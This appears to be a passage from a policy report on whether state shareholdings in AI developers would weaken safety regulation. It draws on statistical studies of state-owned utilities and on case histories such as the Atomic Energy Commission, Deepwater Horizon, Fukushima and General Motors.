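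Sanders's strongest reply, according to Yang's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, is that any member of Congress who starts to discuss sensible AI regulation faces campaign advertising backed by "unlimited" industry money. If so, telling him to write better rules won't help. But the same companies would surely spend even more to stop Congress from taking half their stock. The yearly payments might win enough voters to overcome the companies' opposition, so they are hard to drop from the plan, even though they also give those voters a reason to oppose slowing the industry.

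### A small stake without votes

Most of the argument for control no longer applies if the government owns 5% of a developer and can't vote. The government would learn little more than other investors do, but it would still gain when the share price rose. Sanders himself dismisses such offers. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), he describes them as giving "5% of our profits back into the government", and he told reporters that the public needs the ability "to stand up and say no".

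The government might negotiate extra rights along with a small stake, such as a board observer seat, early notice of large training runs, or a veto over the release of models that fail a safety test. But the benefit would then come from those rights and not from the 5%. The government could hold the same rights through a golden share with no claim on profits, like the one in US Steel, and so avoid most of the financial conflict.

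A golden share of this kind fits the argument for control better than Altman's proposal, which offers the public money, or Sanders's, which offers it both money and power. It would also closely resemble a licence. A law requiring a regulator's approval before release would give the state the same veto, apply it to every developer, and let a company that was refused approval ask for reasons and appeal. The golden share's main practical advantage is that a single willing company could agree to it without waiting for Congress to pass such a law.

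## Statistical evidence on how states regulate firms they own

For decades, governments have regulated companies they partly own, mostly telephone, energy and water companies. Researchers comparing these companies with similar private ones have mostly found that regulators treated the partly state-owned ones somewhat more gently. The advantage tends to be smaller where the regulator has more protection from ministers. None of this research concerns AI developers, and very little of it covers stakes as small as the 5% that OpenAI has discussed.

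An ideal test would assign state shareholdings to companies at random, then compare how regulators treated companies with and without them. In practice, governments choose which companies to keep. They may keep the most profitable ones, or ones that serve poor areas and break more rules for that reason. Either choice could produce a difference between state-owned and private companies that has nothing to do with the regulator. Much of the work in these studies goes into ruling out such explanations, with mixed success.

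### What newcomers paid state-owned telephone companies

When European countries opened their telephone markets in the 1990s, new companies' customers still needed to call people on the old monopoly's network. The new companies paid the old monopoly, known as the incumbent, a fee for each minute of these calls, and regulators oversaw the fee. A high fee brought the incumbent money and raised its competitors' costs, so the fee is a good place to look for favouritism by regulators.

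The economists Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) compared these fees from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries that then made up the EU, and found that fees were higher where the state owned more of the incumbent. Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), in *Reluctant regulation*, take this as a sign that governments influence regulation to favour incumbents in which they hold a stake. Edwards and Waverman also built a database of the institutions that governed each country's regulator, and found that state-owned incumbents had a smaller advantage where those institutions gave the regulator more independence from the government.

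The study covers only fifteen countries over seven years, so it is better evidence that independence helps than of how much it helps. It is also hard to rule out that some lasting feature of the countries that kept their shares, such as an expensive rural network or a habit of protecting national companies, would have made fees high even if they had sold.

Formal rules are also an imperfect measure of a regulator's independence. The chair of a legally independent regulator could still take instructions from the minister, while a chair with weak legal protection could ignore them. A study that relies on the rules may therefore understate or overstate how useful independence is, depending on whether governments that wrote good rules also respected them.

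Bauer (2005), in *Regulation and state ownership*, found weak evidence of the same pattern in European telecommunications between 2000 and 2004. Incumbents with state shareholders seemed to get more favourable interconnection prices, and the effect diminished as countries established more independent regulation.

Timing may partly explain why the effect was weaker in Bauer's data. Of the 14 EU countries that Bortolotti and colleagues list, seven created their telecoms regulator in 1996 or 1997. By 2000, when Bauer's data begin, these regulators had existed for roughly three years or more, and the worst favouritism may already have been over. Edwards and Waverman's data start in 1997, so they include those early years.

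Bauer also asked whether governments used their shares to get public benefits from the incumbents, which is close to what Senator Sanders hopes to do with AI companies. Telephone companies often have to serve remote or poor customers at a loss. Bauer found no clear evidence that governments imposed more of these duties without compensation on the companies they owned, as one might expect if ownership gave them more control. Those companies may therefore have enjoyed slightly better prices without the public getting any visible social service in return.

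Bauer credited independent regulation, appeals and competition review with protecting the market from partly state-owned incumbents. A newcomer that thought a fee was too high could complain to someone other than the regulator. American AI developers have much less of this protection against export controls.

### What investors expected from regulators

Regulators decide more than telephone fees, and a company's market value should reflect all the regulatory treatment that investors expect it to get. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore used market value to study 88 listed utilities and transport operators in the same 15 EU countries between 1994 and 2005. They focused on the 57 that sold telephone services or energy, because EU governments had to hand regulation of those industries to independent agencies.

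Their measure of value is the market-to-book ratio. It takes a company's total assets, replaces the accounting value of its shares with their market value, and divides the result by total assets. If a company has assets of €100 million, and its shares are worth €40 million in the accounts but €79 million on the stock market, the ratio is

(100 − 40 + 79) ÷ 100 = 1.39,

which happens to be the average in the sample. A higher ratio means that investors expect the company to earn more from what it owns.

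Creating an independent regulator seems to have made state ownership more attractive to investors. Bortolotti and colleagues first compared companies in which the state controlled at least 30% with the rest. Before the regulator was created, the state-controlled companies had a lower ratio of value to assets than the private ones. Three years afterwards, their ratio was about 15% higher than that of the private companies, whose average had fallen from 1.33 to 1.22.

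This is puzzling, since an independent regulator is supposed to stop ministers from helping their own companies. To explain it, Bortolotti and colleagues argue that when a ministry both owned and regulated a utility, it often used the company to keep prices low and employ more people than necessary, so private investors stayed away. Handing regulation to an agency ended some of this. But if the agency was independent only on paper, ministers could still press it for high prices or barriers against competitors, and collect dividends from the company. Private investors could share the benefit by buying stock alongside the state. Bortolotti and colleagues call this arrangement "reluctant regulation".

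If they are right, the effect should appear mainly where little restrains the government. They tested this with an index of how many political actors, such as coalition partners or a second chamber, can block a decision. Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany scored highest on average, and Greece, Portugal, Spain and Italy lowest. They also separated countries by how closely each party's share of seats matched its share of votes, because disproportional elections tend to produce strong single-party governments. The table gives their basic estimates for telephone and energy companies under an independent regulator.

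| Companies | Change in market-to-book ratio if the state's stake rose from 0 to 100% | Probability of an estimate this far from zero if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.52 | 4.6% |
| In countries with weaker checks on government | +0.28 | 12.5% |
| In countries with stronger checks | −2.08 | 3.8% |
| In countries with less proportional elections | +0.44 | 3.6% |
| In countries with more proportional elections | −0.52 | 33.5% |
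| All except British companies | 0.00 | 99.6% |

Consistent with the theory, state ownership was associated with higher value where governments faced few obstacles, and with lower value or no clear difference where they faced many. In the countries with weaker checks, moving from no state ownership to full ownership lowered the ratio by about 0.52 if a ministry regulated the company, but raised it once an agency took over.

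The sizes of the estimated effects are much less convincing. The estimate for all companies is larger than the estimate for any group. This is possible because companies can move between groups over time and the model treats each group separately, but it suggests that the numbers are fragile. The result for strong checks comes from only 22 companies. Leaving out British companies, most of which had no state shareholder, makes the overall effect vanish. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the results without Britain as very similar to the others. That is fair for the countries with weaker checks, where the estimate is +0.38 and unlikely to be due to chance, but generous for the sample as a whole.

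Cause and effect might also run the other way, because a government may keep its shares in a company because they are valuable. To allow for this, Bortolotti and colleagues used instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on the variation in ownership that other factors predict. They used political conditions to predict both state ownership and the creation of an independent regulator. The total effect of ownership was large (+1.93) when they used the index of checks and close to zero (+0.11) when they used the proportionality of elections. In both versions, the arrival of the regulator made state ownership more valuable than before, so that finding is fairly robust, but it is less certain whether state-owned companies ended up more highly valued than private ones.

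A more basic limit is that Bortolotti and colleagues infer regulators' favours from share prices, which can be high for other reasons, and did not observe any favours directly. They consider whether state-owned companies were just better run, and reasonably reply that good management should raise a company's value in every country, including those with strong checks on government.

The possibility that investors expected a rescue is harder to rule out. A government is more likely to save a company it partly owns, and governments with few checks on them can do this more easily, so the expectation of a rescue would produce much the same pattern as biased regulation. Bortolotti and colleagues cite research on corporate bonds that found each extra percentage point of government ownership was associated with borrowing costs about three-quarters of a basis point lower (a basis point is a hundredth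 of a percentage point). For a 5% stake, the difference is less than four basis points. An AI developer with $10 billion of debt would save around $3.75 million a year, which is trivial for a company of that size but still an advantage its competitors would lack.

Private companies can also win lenient regulation, by borrowing heavily. In earlier work on the same European utilities, Bortolotti, Cambini, Rondi and a co-author found that privately controlled companies under independent regulators carried more debt than state-controlled ones, and that their debt was associated with higher regulated prices. A regulator may hesitate to set a price so low that it could bankrupt the company that supplies a city's electricity. State-controlled companies apparently did not need this tactic. Regulation is therefore imperfect under either kind of ownership, and a government that sold its AI shares would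 still have to regulate developers that had borrowed enormous sums.

### Public operators under American environmental law

Prices and share values have little to do with whether a regulator protects people from harm. The best evidence on that question comes from American environmental law, which applies the same standards to public and private operators. Konisky and Teodoro (*When Governments Regulate Governments*) studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and almost 90% of the water utilities.

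They asked whether public operators broke the law more often than private ones, and whether regulators punished them less when they did. Their models control for factors such as a facility's size and past violations, a utility's water source, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county.

| Outcome | Typical level | Public operators compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|---|
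| Power plant or hospital breaks air pollution rules during the year | 11% of facilities | 9% higher |
| Power plant or hospital is a "high-priority violator" | 5% of facilities | 20% higher |
| Health violations at a water utility | 0.15 a year | 14% higher |
| Testing and reporting violations at a water utility | 0.69 a year | 29% higher |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
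| A fine after an air violation | | 20% less likely |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on punishment. All four differences in the first part of the table are statistically significant, and they appear in two industries with very different problems. The gap is widest for testing and reporting, where managers have the most control. Dirty source water can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility, but the utility's own staff are responsible for missed samples.

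Of the three comparisons of enforcement, only the one about fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result is still meaningful because their data cover practically every large utility in the country, not a sample. But even when the records are complete, chance affects which violations attract an inspector's attention, so a result that chance could easily produce is still weak evidence. When they extended the air pollution analysis to all types of large facility, the difference in violations was also no longer significant. They attribute this to mixing very different facilities, since comparing a city incinerator with a private aluminium smelter isn't informative.

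An earlier study of drinking water concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its own figures show several differences by ownership, and that these broadly agree with their findings once one accounts for the studies' different methods. Underreporting could also distort the results, because states fail to report many violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator. If states were more lenient in reporting public utilities, as Konisky and Teodoro suspect, the true gap would be larger than the one they measured.

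The regulator in this study was usually not the owner. The EPA and the states enforce both laws, but local governments own 87% of the public power plants and about 95% of the public water utilities. The EPA gains nothing when a city's water department saves money, so a financial conflict of interest can't explain why the EPA would be lenient.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to politics. A public manager who needs a new filter has to persuade elected officials to raise water bills, while a private company can usually pass the cost on to customers more easily. Breaking the rules is also less risky for a public operator, because it has no shareholders to lose and the regulator can hardly close it down. For example, they note that the EPA could not put the US Navy out of business for polluting.

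The regulator makes a similar calculation. Let *T* be the cost to the regulator of tolerating a violation, *K* the cost of imposing a penalty, and *q* the probability that the violator gets the penalty overturned. If an overturned penalty leaves the regulator no better off than if it had tolerated the violation, it will punish only when

*T* > *K* + *qT*.

Suppose a regulator loses 10 units by tolerating a violation and 6 by imposing a penalty. If the violator has a 20% chance of overturning the penalty, the regulator's average loss from punishing is 8 (6 plus 20% of 10), so it punishes. If the chance is 50%, the average loss is 11, so it tolerates the violation. Public bodies often have allies in the legislature, so their chance of overturning a penalty, *q*, tends to be higher. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost several court rulings over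 a dam and then got Congress to exempt it. The regulator's loss from imposing a penalty, *K*, may also be higher, because officials can see the managers of a public utility as colleagues or may depend on the service it provides.

This theory is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Konisky and Teodoro observed violations and penalties, not what regulators were thinking, and public operators may simply have less money or harder jobs. A public hospital that can't turn patients away might put off replacing its boiler because it is short of money, however it expects regulators to behave. The study's controls for poverty and income account for only some of these differences.

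State-owned facilities offer a rough check because a state agency may be enforcing the law against its own government. States own 84 of the 186 public hospitals in the data, but only 23 power plants and 41 water utilities. The gap in ordinary air violations appeared for local and federal facilities but not for state-owned ones. This gives little support to the idea that compliance is worse when the same government owns and regulates a facility, but there are too few state-owned facilities to conclude much.

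Regulators were lenient toward public bodies even though the owner and the regulator usually belonged to different levels of government, which is about as much separation as any country achieves. If they were lenient because punishing public bodies is politically damaging, a government that wants to regulate an AI developer it partly owns would not solve the problem by moving its shares to another ministry.

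### How much of this applies to AI developers

Konisky and Teodoro's explanations for why public operators break more rules mostly wouldn't apply to a frontier AI developer in which the government held 5%. The developer would still be a private company in most respects. It would have competitors and demanding shareholders, and it wouldn't need a city council's approval to hire more safety staff.

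Some of the proposed reasons why regulators punish state-owned firms less also apply to AI developers. A developer can appeal to friends in politics, as the head of a state-owned company can, and a government that runs its own services on a developer's models may be reluctant to shut them off. Neither requires the state to own shares, though a shareholding would probably make the developer's appeals more persuasive.

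A small stake differs most from full ownership when a regulator imposes a fine. If a regulator fines a city-owned utility $1 million, the city's residents pay. If it fines an AI developer $1 billion and the government owns 5%, the Treasury collects $1 billion and loses about $50 million on its shares. If the government owned half, as Sanders proposes, it would lose about $500 million. It would still gain money in both cases, so fines would keep most of their deterrent effect as long as officials were willing to impose them.

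The telephone studies are more relevant to the worry about favouritism. In most of those countries, the state owned part of one company and decided what that company's competitors had to pay, much as a government that held shares only in OpenAI would decide when Anthropic could release a model. If the effect that Edwards and Waverman found were proportional to the state's stake, a 5% holding would have raised the fee by only a twentieth as much as full ownership, and new competitors might hardly have noticed.

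Nobody knows whether the effect is proportional to the size of the state's stake. It should be if governments care mainly about the money, but perhaps not if politicians care more about the credit. The European data do include small holdings. At the end of 2005, governments controlled 4.8% of the German energy company E.ON and 7.8% of KPN, the Dutch telephone incumbent. But Bortolotti and colleagues did not compare such companies with ones that had no state shareholder. The only threshold they tested was 30%. In countries with weaker checks on government, companies above that threshold had a ratio about 0.27 higher under an independent regulator, or roughly a fifth of the average. Across all countries, the difference was practically zero.

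These studies also provide no evidence about a government that holds equal stakes in all the leading competitors, as Altman has suggested. European states typically owned the incumbent and not the newcomers. The main danger with equal stakes is that the government would be lenient towards every developer. A comparison between companies can't reveal this because no company would be unaffected.

Safety decisions about AI are also harder to judge than telephone fees. One can compare a fee with the cost of carrying a call or with the fee in a neighboring country. If the fee is too high, the regulator can lower it and order the incumbent to repay the difference. There is no accepted figure for how long a regulator should delay a model with worrying test results, and nobody can repay the victims of a serious accident in the same way. American environmental law is a better comparison in this respect,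 but even there an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions against a legal limit.

The biggest obstacle to collecting similar evidence about AI is that regulators will make too few decisions. Konisky and Teodoro had 49,332 yearly observations of power plants and hospitals for their analysis of ordinary air violations, and the difference they found was about one percentage point. Suppose a researcher wanted to know whether a regulator delayed models from part-owned developers less often than models from their rivals. If the true rates of delay are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of models needed in each group is

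*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Distinguishing a 12% rate from an 11% rate would take about 16,000 models in each group. Detecting even blatant favouritism, with the regulator delaying 20% of rivals' models but only 10% of those from part-owned developers, would take about 196 models in each group.

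If officials reviewed 40 models a year, half of them from part-owned developers, the researcher would have to wait almost ten years. A rival that had suffered bias could have gone out of business by then. EU telecommunications law avoids this problem by outright forbidding combining the roles of owner and regulator.

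## Safety regulators with a stake in the industry they oversaw

Statistics are of little use for studying a regulator that makes only a few dozen decisions a year, but an official inquiry can examine a single decision closely. Investigators can often demand memos and question officials to find out who knew about a danger and why nobody acted on it. Inquiries and official histories cover three agencies that oversaw safety in an industry while they, or the ministry above them, promoted it or collected money from it. In a fourth case, the US Treasury owned most of General Motors while another department regulated car safety. The government held shares only in the GM case, but in all four cases a safety measure could cost the government money or set back an industry it favoured.

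### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme. Walker (2000) writes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* that a 1954 law made the AEC responsible for building nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations, and protecting the public from those stations. Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work.

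The US government's stake in civilian nuclear power was mostly prestige. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would develop it first, and one commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) warned of a "nuclear power race" in 1953. American utilities hesitated because of the cost and the risk of accidents, so the AEC subsidised their research and waived its fuel charges for seven years. The AEC's safety staff reported to the same commissioners who ran this programme, and the commissioners made the final decision on every licence.

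In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run safely there. In June, while the application was still pending, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. The commissioners approved construction on 2 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

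Evidence this direct is rare because officials seldom say they are relaxing a standard to help a programme. The AEC also refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report. In the commissioners' defence, the company still needed a separate licence to operate the reactor, and the AEC's staff had recommended the permit after the company agreed to more tests. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, in a judgment (published by FindLaw) that describes the experts' report as "at best noncommittal". The reactor partly melted in 1966 when a loose metal plate blocked its coolant, but nobody was hurt. The plate had been added late as a safety measure, so the accident is only weak evidence that the commissioners had been wrong.

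By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and their safety depended on emergency systems that would flood an overheating core with water. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took money from research on these systems and spent it on breeder reactors, despite complaints from its safety staff. In tests that ended in early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break in the pipe without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power station, so the tests were far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder.

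Overwork may explain some of this. The safety staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%. The AEC's decision on emergency cooling may also have been reasonable. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that a federal court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, although the court only had to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary. The AEC's interest in promoting nuclear power is clearer from what it researched and hid than from the rules it wrote. Walker thinks officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

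By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulatory work. President Nixon had asked Congress for a new agency partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

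In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the accident found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had neglected overall safety. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry", more than four years after Congress had relieved it of that job. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and presumably many of its habits. After the accident, it paused new operating licences for the whole industry and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The separation made these steps easier because nobody at the NRC had a reactor programme to protect, but the agency evidently needed an accident before it would take them.

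### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. Grossman (2011) writes that interior secretary James Watt created it in 1982 to promote offshore drilling. Its revenue reached about $23 billion in 2008. One director oversaw both revenue and inspections.

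The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 while drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and the well leaked for 87 days. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety".

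The evidence for Graham's claim is mostly indirect, because nobody at the MMS seems to have left a statement as revealing as Vance's. The MMS first proposed compulsory safety-management plans in 1991, met opposition from the industry, and still had not required them when the rig exploded. Its rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the explosion. Days earlier, the agency had taken less than 90 minutes to approve BP's revised plan for sealing the well.

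An agency might behave this way because it wanted more oil revenue, or because it was short of money and skill. ARCUS reports that the commission found the agency's funding had stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. About 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission also traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. Even a well-funded inspector might have missed these mistakes.

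Interior secretary Ken Salazar replaced the Minerals Management Service (MMS) within weeks of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The department moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. In January 2011, the co-chairs of the commission investigating the spill complained that the new bureau's divisions still reported to the same official. The department put leasing and safety in different bureaus in October 2011. It had also made safety-management plans compulsory in 2010, so it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the separation.

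JURIST's *National Commission on BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill releases final report* (2011) reports that the commission also wanted fees on drilling leases to help pay for a safety agency. The fees would address the shortage of money, but they could recreate the conflict of interest on a smaller scale if the agency's budget rose with the number of leases.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

A private utility, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, but the Japanese government had promoted nuclear power since the 1970s to make Japan less dependent on imported oil. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) led this effort, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the same ministry. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI, wrote safety guidelines and was supposed to check NISA's work.

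Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Japan's parliament set up a commission that interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes several dangers that the regulator, NISA, knew about and left the plant's operator, TEPCO, to deal with.

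Stricter earthquake guidelines appeared in 2006, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO was supposed to finish by June 2009, but it privately moved the deadline to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement and did not insist on it. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had done no reinforcement work at the three reactors that melted down.

NISA had also told operators that they need not plan for a complete loss of electrical power, and then asked them to write the justification. The tsunami caused such a loss. NISA ignored several requests for evidence of the arrangement, and the commission obtained the evidence only by using parliament's legal powers.

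The commission treated NISA's place inside METI as an aggravating factor rather than the main cause. NISA had assured the public that nuclear plants were safe, so a stricter rule might have implied that they weren't, and could have led to lawsuits and shutdowns. Its staff also lacked expertise, and the power companies lobbied hard. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI but did little better, which makes it hard to blame the failure mainly on NISA's place inside the ministry. It failed to bring emergency guidelines up to international standards, partly because it feared that alarmed residents would oppose a plutonium fuel project.

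Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the inquiry, called Fukushima a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed obedience and insularity in Japanese culture. This cultural explanation seems doubtful, because American officials with a similar duty to promote nuclear power had also put off safety questions and kept bad news to themselves.

In 2012 Japan abolished both bodies and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has no ties to METI and whose commissioners are legally independent. That same year, the state took a majority of TEPCO's votes to keep the company from collapsing. The state needed TEPCO's profits to help pay for compensation and the clean-up, and restarting reactors was the obvious way to raise them. But in April 2021 the new regulator effectively banned TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest nuclear plant, because of security failures, including one in which a worker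 entered the control room with a colleague's pass. The ban lasted until December 2023.

A regulator kept a valuable plant closed for more than two and a half years, even though its own government controlled the company that ran it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a government to own part of an AI developer and still regulate it, but the regulator was legally independent and its country had just lived through a nuclear disaster.

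### General Motors and Toyota

The US Treasury owned 61% of General Motors after the 2009 rescue. It cut its stake to about a third when GM listed on the stock market in November 2010, and sold its last shares on 9 December 2013. GM's safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is part of the Transportation Department, so only the president had authority over both the shareholder and the regulator. The Treasury helped choose GM's first directors after the rescue but otherwise stayed out of its daily business.

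The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring could pull it out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM eventually recalled 2.6 million cars, and the administrator of its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA had declined to investigate the airbags in these cars before the Treasury owned any GM shares, although the timing of the recall looks suspicious. A NHTSA official proposed an investigation in September 2007, and the agency turned it down that November. It looked at the airbags again in 2010, when the Treasury did own shares, and again did not investigate. GM's recall committee first considered the switch on 17 December 2013, eight days after the Treasury sold its last shares, and the recall began the following February.

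In a 2015 review of these decisions, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA's staff had misunderstood how the airbags worked and overlooked a police report that pointed to the switch. A single employee did the first screening of all consumer complaints. GM had also misled people, because one of its engineers changed the switch in 2006 without changing the part number. Lawyers for a dead driver's family discovered the change in 2013, which explains the timing of the recall better than the Treasury's sale does.

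While the Treasury owned GM, critics also accused the government of being too hard on GM's competitor Toyota, some of whose cars had accelerated unexpectedly. In February 2010 transportation secretary Ray LaHood told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them, then withdrew the remark the same day. The table compares the two cases.

| | GM's ignition switches | Toyota's unintended acceleration |
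|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's early response | Declined to investigate in 2007 and 2010 | Opened several investigations from 2003 and closed most without finding a defect |
| What brought the problem to light | Evidence from a lawsuit in 2013 | A crash in August 2009 that killed four people |
| NHTSA's fines | $35 million (2014) | About $66 million in total (2010–2012) |
| Settlement of criminal case | $900 million (2015) | $1.2 billion (2014) |

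NHTSA treated Toyota gently too before the 2009 crash. In an internal presentation that July, Toyota boasted of saving $100 million by negotiating a limited recall. The agency became tough after television stations broadcast an emergency call from the car that crashed. It became tough on GM in 2014, when GM's defect was in the headlines and the Treasury had sold its shares, so one can't entirely rule out that the shares had protected GM until then. But NHTSA's weakness is the better explanation, because it accounts for the agency's decisions about both companies, before and during the Treasury's ownership.

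The case of the Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in hybrid, better supports a suspicion of bias. A Volt caught fire in June 2011, three weeks after NHTSA had crash-tested it, but the agency didn't announce an investigation until November. The Treasury still owned about a quarter of GM, and the administration was promoting electric cars. House Republicans accused NHTSA of protecting the government's investment. The agency replied that it had needed time to find the cause, and in January 2012 it concluded that the Volt was no more likely to catch fire than a petrol car. That conclusion may well have been right, but buyers didn't know about the fire for five months.

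GM may also be a rather comforting precedent because the Treasury wanted to sell its stake. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the US government's recent shareholdings as bids for control with no exit strategy. A permanent owner has more time to get into the habit of protecting a company, but a government that plans to sell next month has a stronger reason to delay bad news until after the sale.

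### What the cases can and cannot show

The AEC's history shows how an interest in an industry can distort safety decisions even when officials mean well. Officials know exactly what a delay will cost, while the danger is uncertain, so they approve the project and plan to resolve the doubts later. They may then hide test results that would embarrass the programme. AI officials could easily do the same with a model that gave worrying but ambiguous results.

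Four cases can't show how often this happens. Governments hold inquiries after disasters and scandals, so a regulator that handled a conflict of interest well was probably never the subject of one. Regulators without such a conflict also fail. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the agency still approved Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The statistical studies of utilities are a better guide to frequency, although they provide less evidence of what officials were thinking.

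All four regulators were also short of staff or expertise, so it is hard to separate the effects of that shortage from those of conflict of interest. The two may be connected, because a government that wants an industry to grow has little reason to pay for a regulator that can slow it down. A well-funded AI regulator with good engineers might be less influenced by a government stake than these agencies were.

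### Whether AI divides owner and regulator more than other industries

scenarica argues that state ownership works tolerably well in banking and car-making because the owner and the regulator both want a healthy company. AI is different, on this view, because a safety regulator may have to stop a developer from selling a profitable model.

Regulators and shareholders in the other industries agree less than scenarica suggests. Bank supervisors want banks to fund themselves with more shareholder money, while shareholders often prefer that banks borrow because it raises their returns. Car regulators can order recalls, and GM spent about $4 billion on recalls in 2014. Holding back a dangerous AI model is more like a recall than scenarica allows.

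But there is some truth in the argument. A bank supervisor mainly fears that the bank will fail, which would also wipe out its shareholders. A telephone regulator that sets prices too low may leave customers without a service. In both cases, the regulator has its own reason to keep the company profitable. An AI safety regulator mainly fears harm to other people, which may leave the developer largely unaffected. If criminals used a model to break into hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of the harm. The conflict between owning and regulating a company therefore depends on who would suffer from a failure, and it is just as serious for oil rigs and nuclear plants as for AI.

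Supporters of public ownership can reply that a really serious accident would also destroy the developer's value, so a sensible shareholder would want to prevent it. Suppose a company is worth *V*, a delay would cost it *C*, and the delay would reduce the probability of an accident that destroys the company by *r*. Its shareholders gain from the delay if

*rV* > *C*.

The size of the holding doesn't matter, because a shareholder with 5% bears 5% of both the cost and the loss. If the accident would also do harm *H* to everyone else, society gains from the delay if

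*r*(*V* + *H*) > *C*.

In the earlier example, a delay costs OpenAI 2% of its $852 billion valuation, or about $17 billion. Shareholders gain only if the delay reduces the chance of ruin by more than 2 percentage points. If the accident that ruined the company would also do $5 trillion of harm to other people, the delay is worthwhile for society at any reduction above about 0.3 points. For reductions between 0.3 and 2 points, a good regulator would delay a release that shareholders would want to go ahead.

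If the delay reduced the risk of a ruinous accident by one percentage point, a state that owned 5% of the company would lose $852 million on its shares from the delay and gain back $426 million from the lower risk. In this example, the prospect of an accident halves the state's conflict of interest but does not remove it. The same delay would prevent $50 billion of expected harm to others, so a government that took this harm seriously would give little weight to the remaining $426 million loss. Officials may still give the loss too much weight, because they see the share price every day and the $50 billion appears only in a disputed risk estimate.

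Experience suggests that the fear of ruin is weaker than this arithmetic implies. AEC officials knew that an accident could destroy the young nuclear industry, but still approved the reactor near Detroit. The owners of TEPCO and BP also had strong financial reasons to be careful, but neither company was careful enough. TEPCO's shares lost more than 90% of their value within three months of the tsunami, yet the company had never put a severe accident on its list of risks, according to the National Diet of Japan's commission. BP lost about half its market value in the weeks after the explosion.

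The government's interests in safety and in the share price can also conflict once a product is on sale. Before a release, preventing an accident protects the share price. If testers find a serious flaw afterwards, announcing it will lower the price immediately, while silence will probably be harmless for months. A government that owns shares might then want to delay the announcement, as House Republicans suspected with the Volt.

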